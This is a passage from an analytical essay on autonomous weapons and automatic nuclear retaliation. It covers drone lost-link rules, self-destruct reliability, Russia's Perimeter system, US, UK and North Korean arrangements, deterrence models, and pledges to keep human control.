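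Now suppose the 60 drones lose contact earlier and spend an hour searching. Much more can change in an hour, and the drones also have to choose targets that no pilot has looked at. If a pilot would have vetoed 1 attack in 4, the same rule produces 15 bad attacks instead of one. Many commanders would accept the rule in the first case, but it is much harder to defend in the second. The veto rate could also be much higher in a town than on an empty road.

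One compromise is for the weapon to finish the attack if a pilot has already marked a target, and otherwise to return or disarm. A human would still choose every target, and the enemy couldn't easily stop an attack by jamming its last stretch. But the enemy would respond by jamming further out, before the pilot can mark anything. Pilots would then be under pressure to mark targets earlier, from further away and on worse pictures. They would still choose every target, but their choice would be a weaker safeguard.

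Advanced militaries can also build jam-resistant communications, though Scharre said in his talk that these cost more and have a shorter range. He also describes a hypothetical drone that finds a radar, sends its controllers a picture of it and the surrounding area, and waits for approval. He thinks this would need relatively little bandwidth, so it could work when a live video feed would not. But the drone couldn't receive approval if the enemy jammed the link completely.

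Even a perfect link does not help when the operators are dead, unless another crew is ready to take over. An army that wants to keep control of its weapons after losing operators has to prepare the handover as well as the equipment.

The strongest argument for letting weapons continue after losing contact comes from wars with constant jamming. If an army's drones all abandon their missions at the first interference, they are practically useless, and its soldiers will suffer as a result. But constant jamming is also a reason not to let them continue, because the lost-link rule then governs a large share of flights, not just occasional emergencies. An army that lets its drones search for targets without contact in these conditions has in practice adopted autonomous weapons, even if its policy documents call them something else.

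### Limits set before launch

If nobody can correct a weapon in flight, its operator can still limit what it is able to do. Designers mainly restrict how long it searches, how large an area it covers, what kinds of target it may attack, and how many attacks it can make. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a malfunctioning weapon could do before someone corrects it or it stops. This depends on the weapon's warhead, rate of attack, ammunition, and range, and on how long it takes someone to step in. Nobody can step in once a weapon has lost contact, so it could keep doing harm until it runs out of fuel or ammunition.

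| Weapon | Time | Area | Attacks per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | about 4.5 minutes | around a known or likely radar | 1 |
| LOCAAS (tested, never fielded) | until its fuel ran out | 62 square miles, more for closer targets | 1 |
| Harpy | over 2.5 hours | potentially hundreds of kilometres | 1 |
| Autonomous radar-hunting drone (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | potentially thousands of miles | until its missiles ran out |

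LOCAAS was a small American flying weapon, developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid. It compared what its sensors detected with a library of approved targets and would attack only if it found a match. According to Work, the tests succeeded, but Pentagon leaders worried about mistaken attacks, particularly over larger areas and longer flights, and never put it into service. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have cost more and given the enemy a link to attack, for example by jamming it.

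How well a limit on target type prevents mistaken attacks depends on the surroundings. CAPTOR, an American mine from 1979, sat on the deep seabed and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It could wait without human oversight, yet Work rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low, because CAPTOR ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were. This last protection depends on someone keeping the records, which tends not to happen once a weapon is abandoned. A rule that allows attacks on trucks in a farming valley gives much less protection, because farmers have trucks too.

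Limiting each weapon to one attack helps a great deal, but it doesn't limit how many attacks an army can make. A hundred drones with one warhead each can make a hundred attacks, and if they all run the same software, they may all make the same mistake. Scharre points out that human errors tend to differ from person to person, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to misjudge the same thing in the same way on the same day.

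He compares this kind of failure to a runaway gun. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) explains that this is a machine gun with a defect that keeps it firing after the gunner releases the trigger, until the ammunition runs out. The gunner can still break the ammunition belt or try to keep the barrel pointed somewhere safe. The article argues that autonomous weapons by definition lack this safeguard. That is too strong for weapons with a working link and an attentive supervisor, such as the Altius, but it fits a weapon that has lost contact quite well, because nobody is beside it to intervene.

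The comparison also shows that the limits don't prevent mistaken attacks, but they do reduce how many a weapon can make. A Harpy that mistakes a civilian radar for a military one destroys one civilian radar, while the hypothetical drone in the table could make the same mistake with every missile on board. According to the article, this can happen even when the weapon isn't faulty, because software that works exactly as its designers intended can still apply a bad rule repeatedly.

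A malfunctioning weapon can be a serious nuisance even if it attacks nobody. Scharre, who credits the point to the researcher John Borrie, compares it to a mad guard dog that no longer obeys its owner. People would have to avoid it as they avoid a minefield, but across a much larger area.

### How well self-destruct devices work

A time limit in software can stop a drone from searching after 30 minutes, but the drone still comes down with explosives that must be destroyed or disarmed. Mines and submunitions, the small bombs that a larger bomb or shell scatters, are the best guide to how reliably self-destruct devices do this, because armies have used many that had these devices and other people have had to clear what was left.

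American forces scattered roughly 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon put the failure rate at about 1 in 10,000, which would have left about a dozen live mines. A clearance contractor reported finding well over a thousand in Kuwait that had not self-destructed, according to the US General Accounting Office's *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002). That implies a failure rate of more than 1%, over a hundred times the official figure. Some of these mines may never have armed properly, in which case their self-destruct timers would not have started. Those mines would be less dangerous, but someone would still have to remove them.

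The M85, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct fuse, did worse. Its failure rate in tests was around 1%, but King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, studied what Israeli strikes left behind in southern Lebanon in 2006 and found that up to about one in ten had failed. Test ranges tend to be flat and hard, while submunitions used in war land in mud, orchards and rubble, often at bad angles. The main fuse and its backup go through the same landing, so a bad one can disable both, which is the same kind of common-cause failure as in the radar stations.

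Even a small failure rate can also leave many live warheads. If 1,000 drones a day came down and relied on self-destruction, a 1% failure rate would leave 10 live warheads a day, or about 3,650 a year. A 10% rate would leave about 36,500 a year.

Self-deactivation, in which a weapon becomes harmless by itself, is more dependable when it relies on something running out, such as a battery. A fuse that needs electricity to fire is disabled when its battery dies, even if a timer or detonator has failed. Treaty rules for some mines require self-deactivation as a backup to self-destruction. A small drone's flight battery may last less than an hour, but its fuse can have a separate battery that lasts far longer. Clearance teams can't tell how much charge is left in a crashed drone, so they have to treat every one as live.

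## Has any state built a system to retaliate after its leaders are killed?

A state with nuclear weapons has the drone team's problem on a much larger scale. A decapitation strike, an attack meant to kill or cut off an enemy's leaders before they can respond, could leave hundreds of missiles with nobody to order their use. Any retaliation would then depend on arrangements the leaders had already made. The United States has relied mainly on officers who can act in their place, and Britain relies on a letter written in advance. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a more automated system, which Russia still has.

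Western writers often use "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" as if they meant the same thing. Pavel Podvig, an independent researcher on Russian nuclear forces, thinks this causes much of the confusion. According to Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Perimeter is only a set of rockets that deliver a launch order, and there are several other ways to deliver it. "Dead Hand" is a loose name for the wider approach, in which reserve command posts can order retaliation after the leaders are gone. So people who disagree about whether Perimeter is automatic may be talking about different equipment.

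### From the alarm to the launch

In peacetime, Soviet missile forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leaders had issued a "preliminary command" (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). When the early-warning system raised an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff, the top military body, would set up a conference call. The call probably had to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent the preliminary command from terminals known as nuclear suitcases.

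The preliminary command opened the channels that could carry a launch order and allowed at least one reserve command post to give that order later if certain conditions held. The command didn't launch anything itself, so leaders could issue it without being sure that an attack was under way.

Accounts differ on when officials would have switched the system on. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), which relays research by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, they would have done it in a crisis. Podvig thinks they would normally have waited until the early-warning system detected missiles. In Thompson's account, the system would stay armed throughout a crisis, which can last for weeks, whereas a missile attack lasts less than an hour.

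Once armed, the system monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected them, it checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and no further signs of attack came for a while, it shut down on the assumption that somebody was alive to give orders. Thompson put this wait at between 15 minutes and an hour, in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Dead Hand*. If the links had failed, authority passed to the reserve command post.

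Requiring explosions as well as silence guards against a cut cable or a solar storm. It protects less well against a single warhead hitting Moscow by accident, which could satisfy both conditions. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for one explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident. If that explosion had killed them, the people in the reserve post would have had to make the same judgement, assuming they had any say.

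The launch order then went to the command rockets, which would fly over the country for about half an hour, transmitting codes to the nuclear missiles below. Surviving missiles in silos would launch by themselves, even if their crews were dead or unwilling. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. The missiles would fly to targets planners had already chosen, so the system could start an attack after its operators' deaths but would not search for targets itself.

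РБК's *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, an explainer from a Russian business news outlet, traces the rockets to a secret 1974 government decree, issued out of fear that enemy jamming would block ordinary communication channels. The government gave the work to a design bureau in Dnipropetrovsk. The rockets could fly about 4,500 kilometres. The system went on combat duty in January 1985.

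The Soviet Union had tested it two months earlier, on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart and at first saw nothing unusual. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, explained in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the first missile had ordered the second to launch. He wrote that the first, a command rocket, left the Kapustin Yar test site and signalled to a nuclear-capable missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka. РБК gives the same route for the second missile but reports that the command rocket took off from near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus.

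The test is good evidence that the rockets could relay an order, but it provides little evidence about who would have given the order in a war, because the General Staff was alive and had started the exercise.

### Who gives the order?

David Hoffman, an American journalist who wrote a book about the system, describes a globe-shaped bunker deep underground with three duty officers inside. In an interview reproduced in The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, he said the officers would have to decide whether to launch the command rockets if the Kremlin was gone and the conditions held. He called them a "human firewall" in his interview with ABC News.

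Hoffman also says that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes what seems to be the same idea, citing Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces. Once someone armed it, the system would have launched the command rockets unless it received an order to stop within a set time. This is a dead man's switch, like the drone on the roof. The planners rejected it because they might have been unable to stop it once it had started, and the same objection applies fairly well to the drone.

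Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, helped build Perimeter. Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on Hoffman's book, reports that Yarynich considered the officers who crewed it a "last layer of sanity". He thought they might refuse to launch even during a real attack, since retaliation would achieve nothing if half the world was already in ruins.

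Blair's 1993 article gives the crew much less to do. Blair wrote that a small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". In his account, the electronics detect the break in communications and the explosions, put together the launch order with its codes, and transmit it. The phrase "mechanical procedures" is weak evidence that a person makes the final decision, though some people cite Blair for that claim.

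Interviews with former Soviet officials raise the possibility of a fully automatic system, according to a summary called *the dead hand* (2009). The summary also reports doubts about the system's reliability and about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the interviews come from a study that the contractor BDM prepared for the Pentagon in 1995 and that the Archive later published.

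| Account | What launches the command rockets | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | Three officers decide | Testimony, including Yarynich's |
| Blair, 1993 | Electronics, with a small crew for mechanical steps | Interviews with Russian designers and operators; U.S. officials confirmed key details |
| Interviews in the BDM study | Possibly electronics alone | Former officials' memories |
| Podvig | A person at a central or reserve command post | Soviet documents, interviews and Yarynich's book |

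Hoffman, Thompson and Podvig all rely on Yarynich to some extent, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* describes Thompson's magazine article as based on an interview with him. Their three accounts of a human crew are therefore not independent. Yarynich had inside knowledge of the system, but he had also helped to build it and might have preferred to remember it as sane.

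The BDM interviews have their own weaknesses. The men interviewed, many of them old and ill, were describing secret work from years before. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), the doctoral thesis of the study's senior author, mentions that four actual or prospective interviewees died during the research. An official could also have known about a design for an automatic system without knowing whether anyone had built it.

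The best single piece of evidence is a 1985 Communist Party Central Committee document that Podvig cites. Its author complained that a proposal for an automatic mode was receiving too little attention. The leaders would have switched this mode on only in a "threatening period" and told the adversary that they had done so. Someone lobbying for an automatic mode inside the Soviet government had no obvious reason to pretend that it didn't exist, so the complaint is strong evidence that the system was not running automatically then. Podvig concludes that it has never operated in this mode. That may well be right, but a document from 1985 can't show what happened afterwards.

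The evidence suggests that a human performed the last step in the 1980s. It is much less clear how much freedom that person had to decide, and Podvig himself says the crew's degree of autonomy is unknown.

### Would the crew have refused?

Keeping a person in the system may make little difference. Podvig imagines an operator deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on, and asks whether the person matters when a wire from the light to the lock would do the same. Hoffman reports that some people who know the system expect that soldiers drilled to follow orders would launch without hesitation, while others expect that they would stop and think.

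One incident supports the second group. The command centre of the Soviet missile forces once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, says that only one missile division went through the procedures and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the error. Beudot says that many officers who received a launch order during exercises tried to call headquarters to confirm it.

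But these officers had a headquarters to call. The crew in the reserve post would have authority only because nobody was answering, so they would have to judge the readings on their own. They might also have known that their families were in the cities that were burning, according to the sensors.

The command rockets also bypassed some of the people who had caught the earlier mistake. An order sent through divisions and regiments passes many officers who can question it, whereas an order from a command rocket goes straight to the missile. This made retaliation after a real attack more reliable, but it would also have made a mistaken order more likely to be carried out. Catching a mistake now depended on the three people in the bunker and the leaders who issued the preliminary command.

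Podvig worries most about that earlier stage. Computers already assess the early-warning data on which the leaders would act, and he thinks fully automating this step could be a real problem. If three frightened officials approve whatever the warning system shows them, the decision is nearly automatic well before anyone in a bunker turns a key.

### What Russia has now

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026), a joint investigation of the system with The Sunday Times and the Russian Dossier Center, used procurement records to study Object 1335, a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military ordered more than 600 kilometres of electric cable for the site and enough steel to build three Eiffel Towers. The Insider's summary of the findings mentions air filters against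 chemical, biological and radioactive contamination, and at least 24 underground chambers.

The records are convincing evidence of a very large building project. They are much weaker evidence for the word "reactivated". Danwatch writes that military analysts had believed for decades that the site was dormant. Podvig replies that Russia never switched the system off, so it could not have switched it back on. He points to a poster, which the Dossier Center found, with a chronology of the military unit at the site. Construction began in 1982, and he reads the later entries as leaving no doubt that the post had been operating for some time before the upgrade. (The Dossier Center quoted Podvig in its own story, as he discloses.)

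This disagreement predates the investigation. In 2009 Hoffman told ABC News that there were some signs that the Russians were shutting down parts of the system, while Blair said that, as far as he knew, its status was essentially unchanged. General Sergei Karakayev, who commands Russia's missile forces, settled at least part of the question in 2011 when he told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, according to Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. He described it as a way to get an order to launchers that other channels could not reach. This fits Podvig's description well but leaves open who would give the order.

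More recent Russian statements vary a lot in value. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded potential adversaries of the system in the summer of 2025, but his threat contained no technical information. *Эксперт Казаков* (Белкин, 2026), a report on a Russian state broadcaster's website, quotes the political philosopher Alexander Kazakov as saying that the system works around the clock, has never been switched off and has been modernised. Kazakov belongs to a foreign policy council and does not speak for the military.

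Publications by Russian officers are more informative. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who took part in the upgrade, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation at Object 1335 on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. They may be describing a restart or new equipment in a system that was already working, since armies run trials in both cases.

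Khalin also wrote that the upgraded system can work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In Russian technical usage, an automatic system, unlike an automated one, does not need an operator. In 2026 he wrote that the site had the technical capability for an automatic retaliatory strike. Podvig accepts that such a mode exists and says it already did in the 1980s. Yet The Insider quotes him as saying that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. Podvig's statements are compatible if the first is about how the command post produces an order and the second is only about the rockets, which need that order.

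A retired general who worked on the upgrade says the system can launch without an operator, but no public source shows which mode Russia uses. Procurement records don't show which, since either mode would need the same steel and cable. The reasons for the upgrade are also uncertain. *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), an article in the Russian government's newspaper, quotes the nuclear analyst Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia and regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of having nuclear forces.

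### Leaving the decision to people

The United States faced the same danger and built similar hardware. From 1963 to 1991 it had the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a radio transmitter on top of a rocket. In a nuclear war, the Air Force could have fired it over the missile fields to broadcast a launch code. The military also used airborne command posts, aircraft whose crews can launch the missiles if the underground centres are destroyed. It still has such aircraft, the E-6B Mercury. According to The War Zone, both the rockets and the aircraft require a person to decide to use them.

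American missiles have equipment that responds when a launch crew goes silent, but they still need a valid launch code from outside. Crews must send what amounts to a stand-down order every six hours. If a crew doesn't respond to the prompt within ten minutes, the equipment treats the crew as lost and starts looking for a launch command from an aircraft. When Air Force Magazine described this in 2020, some readers thought it sounded like an American Dead Hand. Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, pointed out that another launch centre can answer in the crew's place, that missing the prompt only leads to further inquiries, and that no command aircraft are normally in the air to respond.

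The American system is probably the most useful example for anyone designing a weapon that might keep running after its operator dies. It has the same uncertain evidence of a death as the drone on the roof, but it responds by looking for another human. If the crew were alive and had missed the prompt, very little would happen. A Perimeter-style system in automatic mode, or a drone that attacks when its signal stops, responds to the same uncertainty by attacking.

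Blair argued in 1993 that the United States nevertheless had its own version of the doomsday machine, one that relied on people. American commanders had been given authority in advance to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, which are nearly the same conditions as Perimeter's. This pre-delegation existed in various forms from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and Blair presumed it was still in effect when he wrote. He also said the military held all the codes it needed for a full strike, despite a widespread belief that only the president could supply them.

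Pre-delegation lets a commander consider things that no sensor measures, such as whether the political situation makes an attack plausible. The commander can also decide to do nothing. But it also allows more people to start a nuclear war, and one of them may be mistaken or too willing to believe the worst. Blair wanted the president to revoke any such authority.

Britain has the simplest arrangement. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, and each submarine carries its copy in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government. The letters are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, their letters are destroyed unopened.

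The commander still has to work out from a distance whether the government is gone. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. That is another inference from silence, but the commander of a hidden submarine can wait for days and look for other evidence. A British prime minister can also use the letter to forbid retaliation, whereas Perimeter passed on the leaders' permission to retaliate.

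### North Korea's law

North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces requires a nuclear strike to be launched "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangers the command-and-control system over those forces.

The word "automatically" could equally well describe a machine or officers with standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim Jong Un. Such orders would be a form of pre-delegation that leaves officers less discretion than Blair described. The law doesn't mention sensors or explain how anyone would confirm an attack.

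The North Korean condition is also broader than Perimeter's. The Soviet system reportedly required both nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership, while the North Korean text requires only that an attack has endangered the command system. A conventional missile that hit a headquarters and left Kim alive might be enough, depending on how the responsible officers had been told to interpret danger, or how the equipment had been set to detect it.

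## Does automatic retaliation make a country safer?

North Korea published its law, presumably so that foreign governments would read it. Anyone planning to kill Kim Jong Un now has to consider that the attack might trigger a nuclear strike instead of preventing one. If that risk deters them, the law has protected North Korea without a missile launch.

The idea of automatic retaliation predates the hardware. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a "doomsday machine", a computer wired to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth, which would set them off if the Soviet Union did something the United States had forbidden. Kahn used the machine to test what people look for in a deterrent, not to recommend building one. It met most of the criteria, since it was frightening, hard to stop and fairly cheap, but nobody could control it and one mistake would kill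 everyone.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why anyone might want to give up control. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so an enemy who sees this knows it will fight. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation, however, can still back out. Once an attack has destroyed the country, its survivors gain little by killing millions of people in another one. An attacker may hope that they will hold back for that reason, but it can have no such hope if a machine retaliates automatically.

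### What certainty might prevent

A decapitation strike, which aims to kill a country's leaders, is tempting only if it makes retaliation less likely. Suppose an attacker expects a 95% chance of retaliation if the other side's leaders survive, but only 20% if they die in the first few minutes. The attacker then has a strong reason to target the leaders early, before they can scatter. If a device that retaliates automatically keeps the chance at 95% either way, killing the leaders gains the attacker almost nothing, and may even leave the attacker worse off because nobody on the other side can agree to a ceasefire.

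Some experimental evidence suggests that automation makes nuclear threats more believable. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) points out that using nuclear weapons against a country that can strike back may be irrational, which gives the other side a reason to doubt the threat. The researchers surveyed British members of Parliament and the public about an imagined crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia, and found that threats seemed more credible when the launch was automated. But these answers are modest evidence of what a government would do in a real crisis, and the scenario involved an invasion rather than a decapitation strike. The paper also accepts that nuclear weapons already seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's own territory, so automation may add little there.

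Automatic retaliation might also make a country's leaders less likely to launch in haste. Leaders who hear that missiles will land in 15 minutes may feel they have to launch at once or lose the chance, even if the warning is doubtful. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes the Soviet dead hand, Perimeter, as a way to relieve this "use or lose" pressure, and Valery Yarynich explained it similarly. A leader who is sure of retaliation can switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, nothing explodes and the system doesn't launch the missiles.

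This would be a large benefit if the system worked as Yarynich described, because many false alarms end quickly, as the one in 1961 did. But a leader who suspects that the system might fail is under the same pressure as before. If the system is switched on during a false alarm, the sensors and the crew in the bunker are the main protection against a mistaken launch until the alarm ends. Leaders who feel safe from decapitation might also take more risks during the crisis.

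There is no publicly known case of a Soviet leader switching Perimeter on and waiting to see whether an alarm was real. The theory that the system would calm leaders is sensible and comes from somebody who knew it well, but nobody outside Russia can say whether this effect ever prevented a launch.

### An American dead hand

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States build something similar. They argued that the country had designed much of its nuclear command system for missiles launched from deep inside the Soviet Union, which left time to react. They thought hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and military AI were shortening that time so much that a president might be unable to make a considered decision and send out the orders. They suggested an AI system that would detect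 an attack, choose a response that people had decided on in advance, and direct the forces.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described this as giving AI control over the launch button. That is slightly oversimplified, because people would have decided beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. But they would not be there to decide whether a particular attack was real.

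Despite its title, the proposal differs from Perimeter, which reportedly waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A system meant to cope with shrinking warning time would have to act on the warning itself, before anything had landed, and so would lose the calming effect. The officers in Omaha in 1961 could weigh other intelligence and respond in stages. A system built for speed would need such checks designed in beforehand, and each check would use up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

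Lowther and McGiffin describe the problem more convincingly than they defend their solution. A missile submarine hidden at sea does not have to fire within 15 minutes, so a president with submarines can usually wait, as long as someone with authority can still reach them after an attack. That is an argument for sturdier radios, more command aircraft and a clear line of succession. Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the United States should still not pursue a dead hand.

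Concern about time can also lead to the opposite conclusion. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports that at a forum in New York in November 2026, the Mexican disarmament diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that the speed of AI could leave governments less time to deliberate and defuse a crisis. He accepted that AI might help them identify threats more accurately. He and the two Americans may partly have different software in mind. A president gains four minutes to think if a program spots a false alarm in one minute instead of five, but has no decision to make if the program launches the weapons itself.

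### Secret devices and known ones

A retaliatory device cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it. If the Soviet Union did build a dead hand, it did so without telling the Americans, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* observes that this would seem to defeat the purpose. The same mistake is central to the plot of Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which an American general sends his bombers after the Soviet Union has finished its doomsday machine but before it has announced the device.

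The secrecy makes more sense if Soviet planners mainly wanted to calm their own leaders, since only those leaders would then need to know about the system. This fits Yarynich's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the Soviet military kept almost everything secret, including things it would have benefited from revealing. At least one person in Moscow saw the problem with secrecy, since the 1985 proposal for an automatic mode included telling the adversary when it was on.

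Announcing the device deters an enemy only if the enemy believes the announcement, and a government could easily announce a device that it had never built or had quietly switched off. The government could prove its claim by letting foreign inspectors examine the sensors and software, but the enemy would then learn how to defeat the device.

An enemy who knows about the device and plans a first strike will add the reserve command post to its targets, or look for an attack that does not meet the device's conditions for launching. If those conditions include nuclear explosions, the enemy could try to kill the leaders with conventional missiles. The owner can close that gap by loosening the conditions, as North Korea's wording seems to do, but looser conditions are easier to meet by accident.

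Deception is probably the worst of these problems because a third country, or a group with one stolen warhead, might be able to trigger retaliation against somebody else. Human officers can be deceived too, but they can at least ask who would benefit.

A device that retaliates automatically protects a country almost entirely by deterring attacks. Once warheads have landed, launching the missiles kills millions more people and saves nobody, unless they destroy weapons that the enemy was about to use in a second wave. A government might therefore want its enemy to believe in the device while secretly leaving it disconnected. But engineers and officers would have to know, and if the secret got out, the device would no longer deter anyone.

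### Counting the losses

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack, a retaliation and an accidental launch each count as one unit of loss. Let *p* be the yearly chance of an attack without the device, *q* the yearly chance of an attack with it, and *a* the yearly chance that the device launches by accident.

A country with no means of retaliation has an expected loss of *p* a year. With the device, every attack also brings a retaliation, so each one costs two units, and accidents come on top:

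expected loss with the device = 2*q* + *a*

The device therefore helps only if *p* > 2*q* + *a*.

Suppose the chance of attack is 0.001 a year without the device and 0.0002 with it. Suppose also that an attack counts as a loss of 1 without the device and 2 with it, and that an accidental launch counts as a loss of 1. If the chance of an accidental launch is 0.0001 a year, the device halves the expected annual loss, from 0.001 to 0.0005. If that chance is 0.001, the expected loss rises to 0.0014, and the country is worse off with the device even though it prevents four attacks out of five. The expected loss is the same with or without the device when the chance of an accident is 0.0006 a year, or about one accident in 1,700 years.

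This result depends heavily on what one counts and on what the country already has.

| Illustrative assumptions | Highest accident rate at which the device still helps |
|---|---|
| No other means of retaliation; every loss counts | 0.0006 |
| Same, but an accidental launch also provokes an equal counter-strike | 0.0003 |
| Same counter-strike, but only losses at home count | 0.0008 |
| Human officers can already retaliate, which has cut the chance of attack to 0.00025 | 0.0001 |
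| Same, and the device also prevents launches on false warnings that had a chance of 0.0003 a year | 0.0004 |

The third row comes closest to measuring whether the device makes a country safer, as opposed to the world. It excludes deaths in the enemy's cities, which makes the device look better. People in those cities would reasonably object to that exclusion, and people in countries downwind might too.

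The fourth row describes most governments that could build such a device. They have missiles, submarines and officers who might fire them, so an attacker already faces a serious risk of retaliation. Making retaliation slightly more certain prevents few further attacks, so the device has to be six times safer than in the first row to be worth having. The last row adds Yarynich's argument, which improves the result considerably. If the calming effect is real, it may be a better reason to build the device than deterrence.

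Nobody knows the true values. Perimeter has gone 41 years without an accidental launch, but at the usual 95% confidence, that record cannot rule out an accident rate as high as 7% a year. Showing that the rate is below 0.06% a year would take about 5,000 years without an accident. The system may also have been fully armed for very little of those 41 years, which would make the record even weaker evidence.

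Tests and engineering analysis can supply some of the missing evidence, but they are weakest on common-cause failures and on how people behave. Adding a human operator, for example, lowers the accident rate only if that person sometimes overrides the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025).

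The same source describes Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable. That sounds more like the design Soviet planners reportedly rejected than the one with three officers in a bunker, but the general point is sound. A commitment impresses an enemy because it is hard to undo, which also makes a mistake very dangerous. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* adds that a dead hand could turn a small accident or an unauthorised launch into a much larger war. Counting an accident as a single unit may therefore understate the danger of the device.

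### Would it work for a drone team?

The case for automatic retaliation depends on an enemy who has not attacked yet and has a great deal to lose. Neither condition holds for the drone team in the cellar, which is in the middle of a war and has a Russian unit already looking for it.

Suppose that killing the team saves the enemy ten vehicles over the following month, and that the drone on the roof, once its signal stops, destroys one vehicle half the time. The enemy expects to save ten vehicles and lose half of one, so it fires the shell. The team would need about 20 such drones for the enemy to break even, and it would usually do more good by flying them at targets while everyone was alive.

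The enemy would also have to know about the drones. A team can't reveal that it has them without helping the enemy find its cellar. An army could announce that all its teams have them, but it would then have to accept the false triggers, which outnumbered real deaths by 20 to 1 in the earlier wartime example. A nuclear power might arm one system during one crisis in a decade, whereas an army with 1,000 such drones would run the risk of a false trigger 1,000 times a day.

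The drone would hit whatever its software identified as a target, not specifically whoever fired the shell. That might be a supply truck from a different unit. Enemy commanders already expect drone attacks and would probably see this as another one.

The argument applies better to an armed group with a single important leader whom a state wants to kill. The group could threaten that his death will set off a large drone attack on a city. As in the nuclear case, the threat would be large, public and tied to one person. But anyone who wanted the attack, including a rival in his own group, could cause it by killing him, and a fatal heart attack could also set it off. The state would have good reason to find and destroy the drones first, and a group in hiding can't protect them as Russia protects a bunker under a mountain. Armed groups can also threaten revenge without an automatic system, because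 their surviving members are often eager to take it.

Armies still have a reason to let a drone finish attacking a truck after the drone's operator dies, because destroying the truck is useful whether or not the threat of losing it deterred anyone.

### Promises to keep people in control

Several nuclear powers have publicly promised not to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review and a British defence policy on AI made similar promises that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

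In December 2024, the US Congress used its annual defence act to make it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The policy has no penalty attached. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill that would have denied federal money to any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

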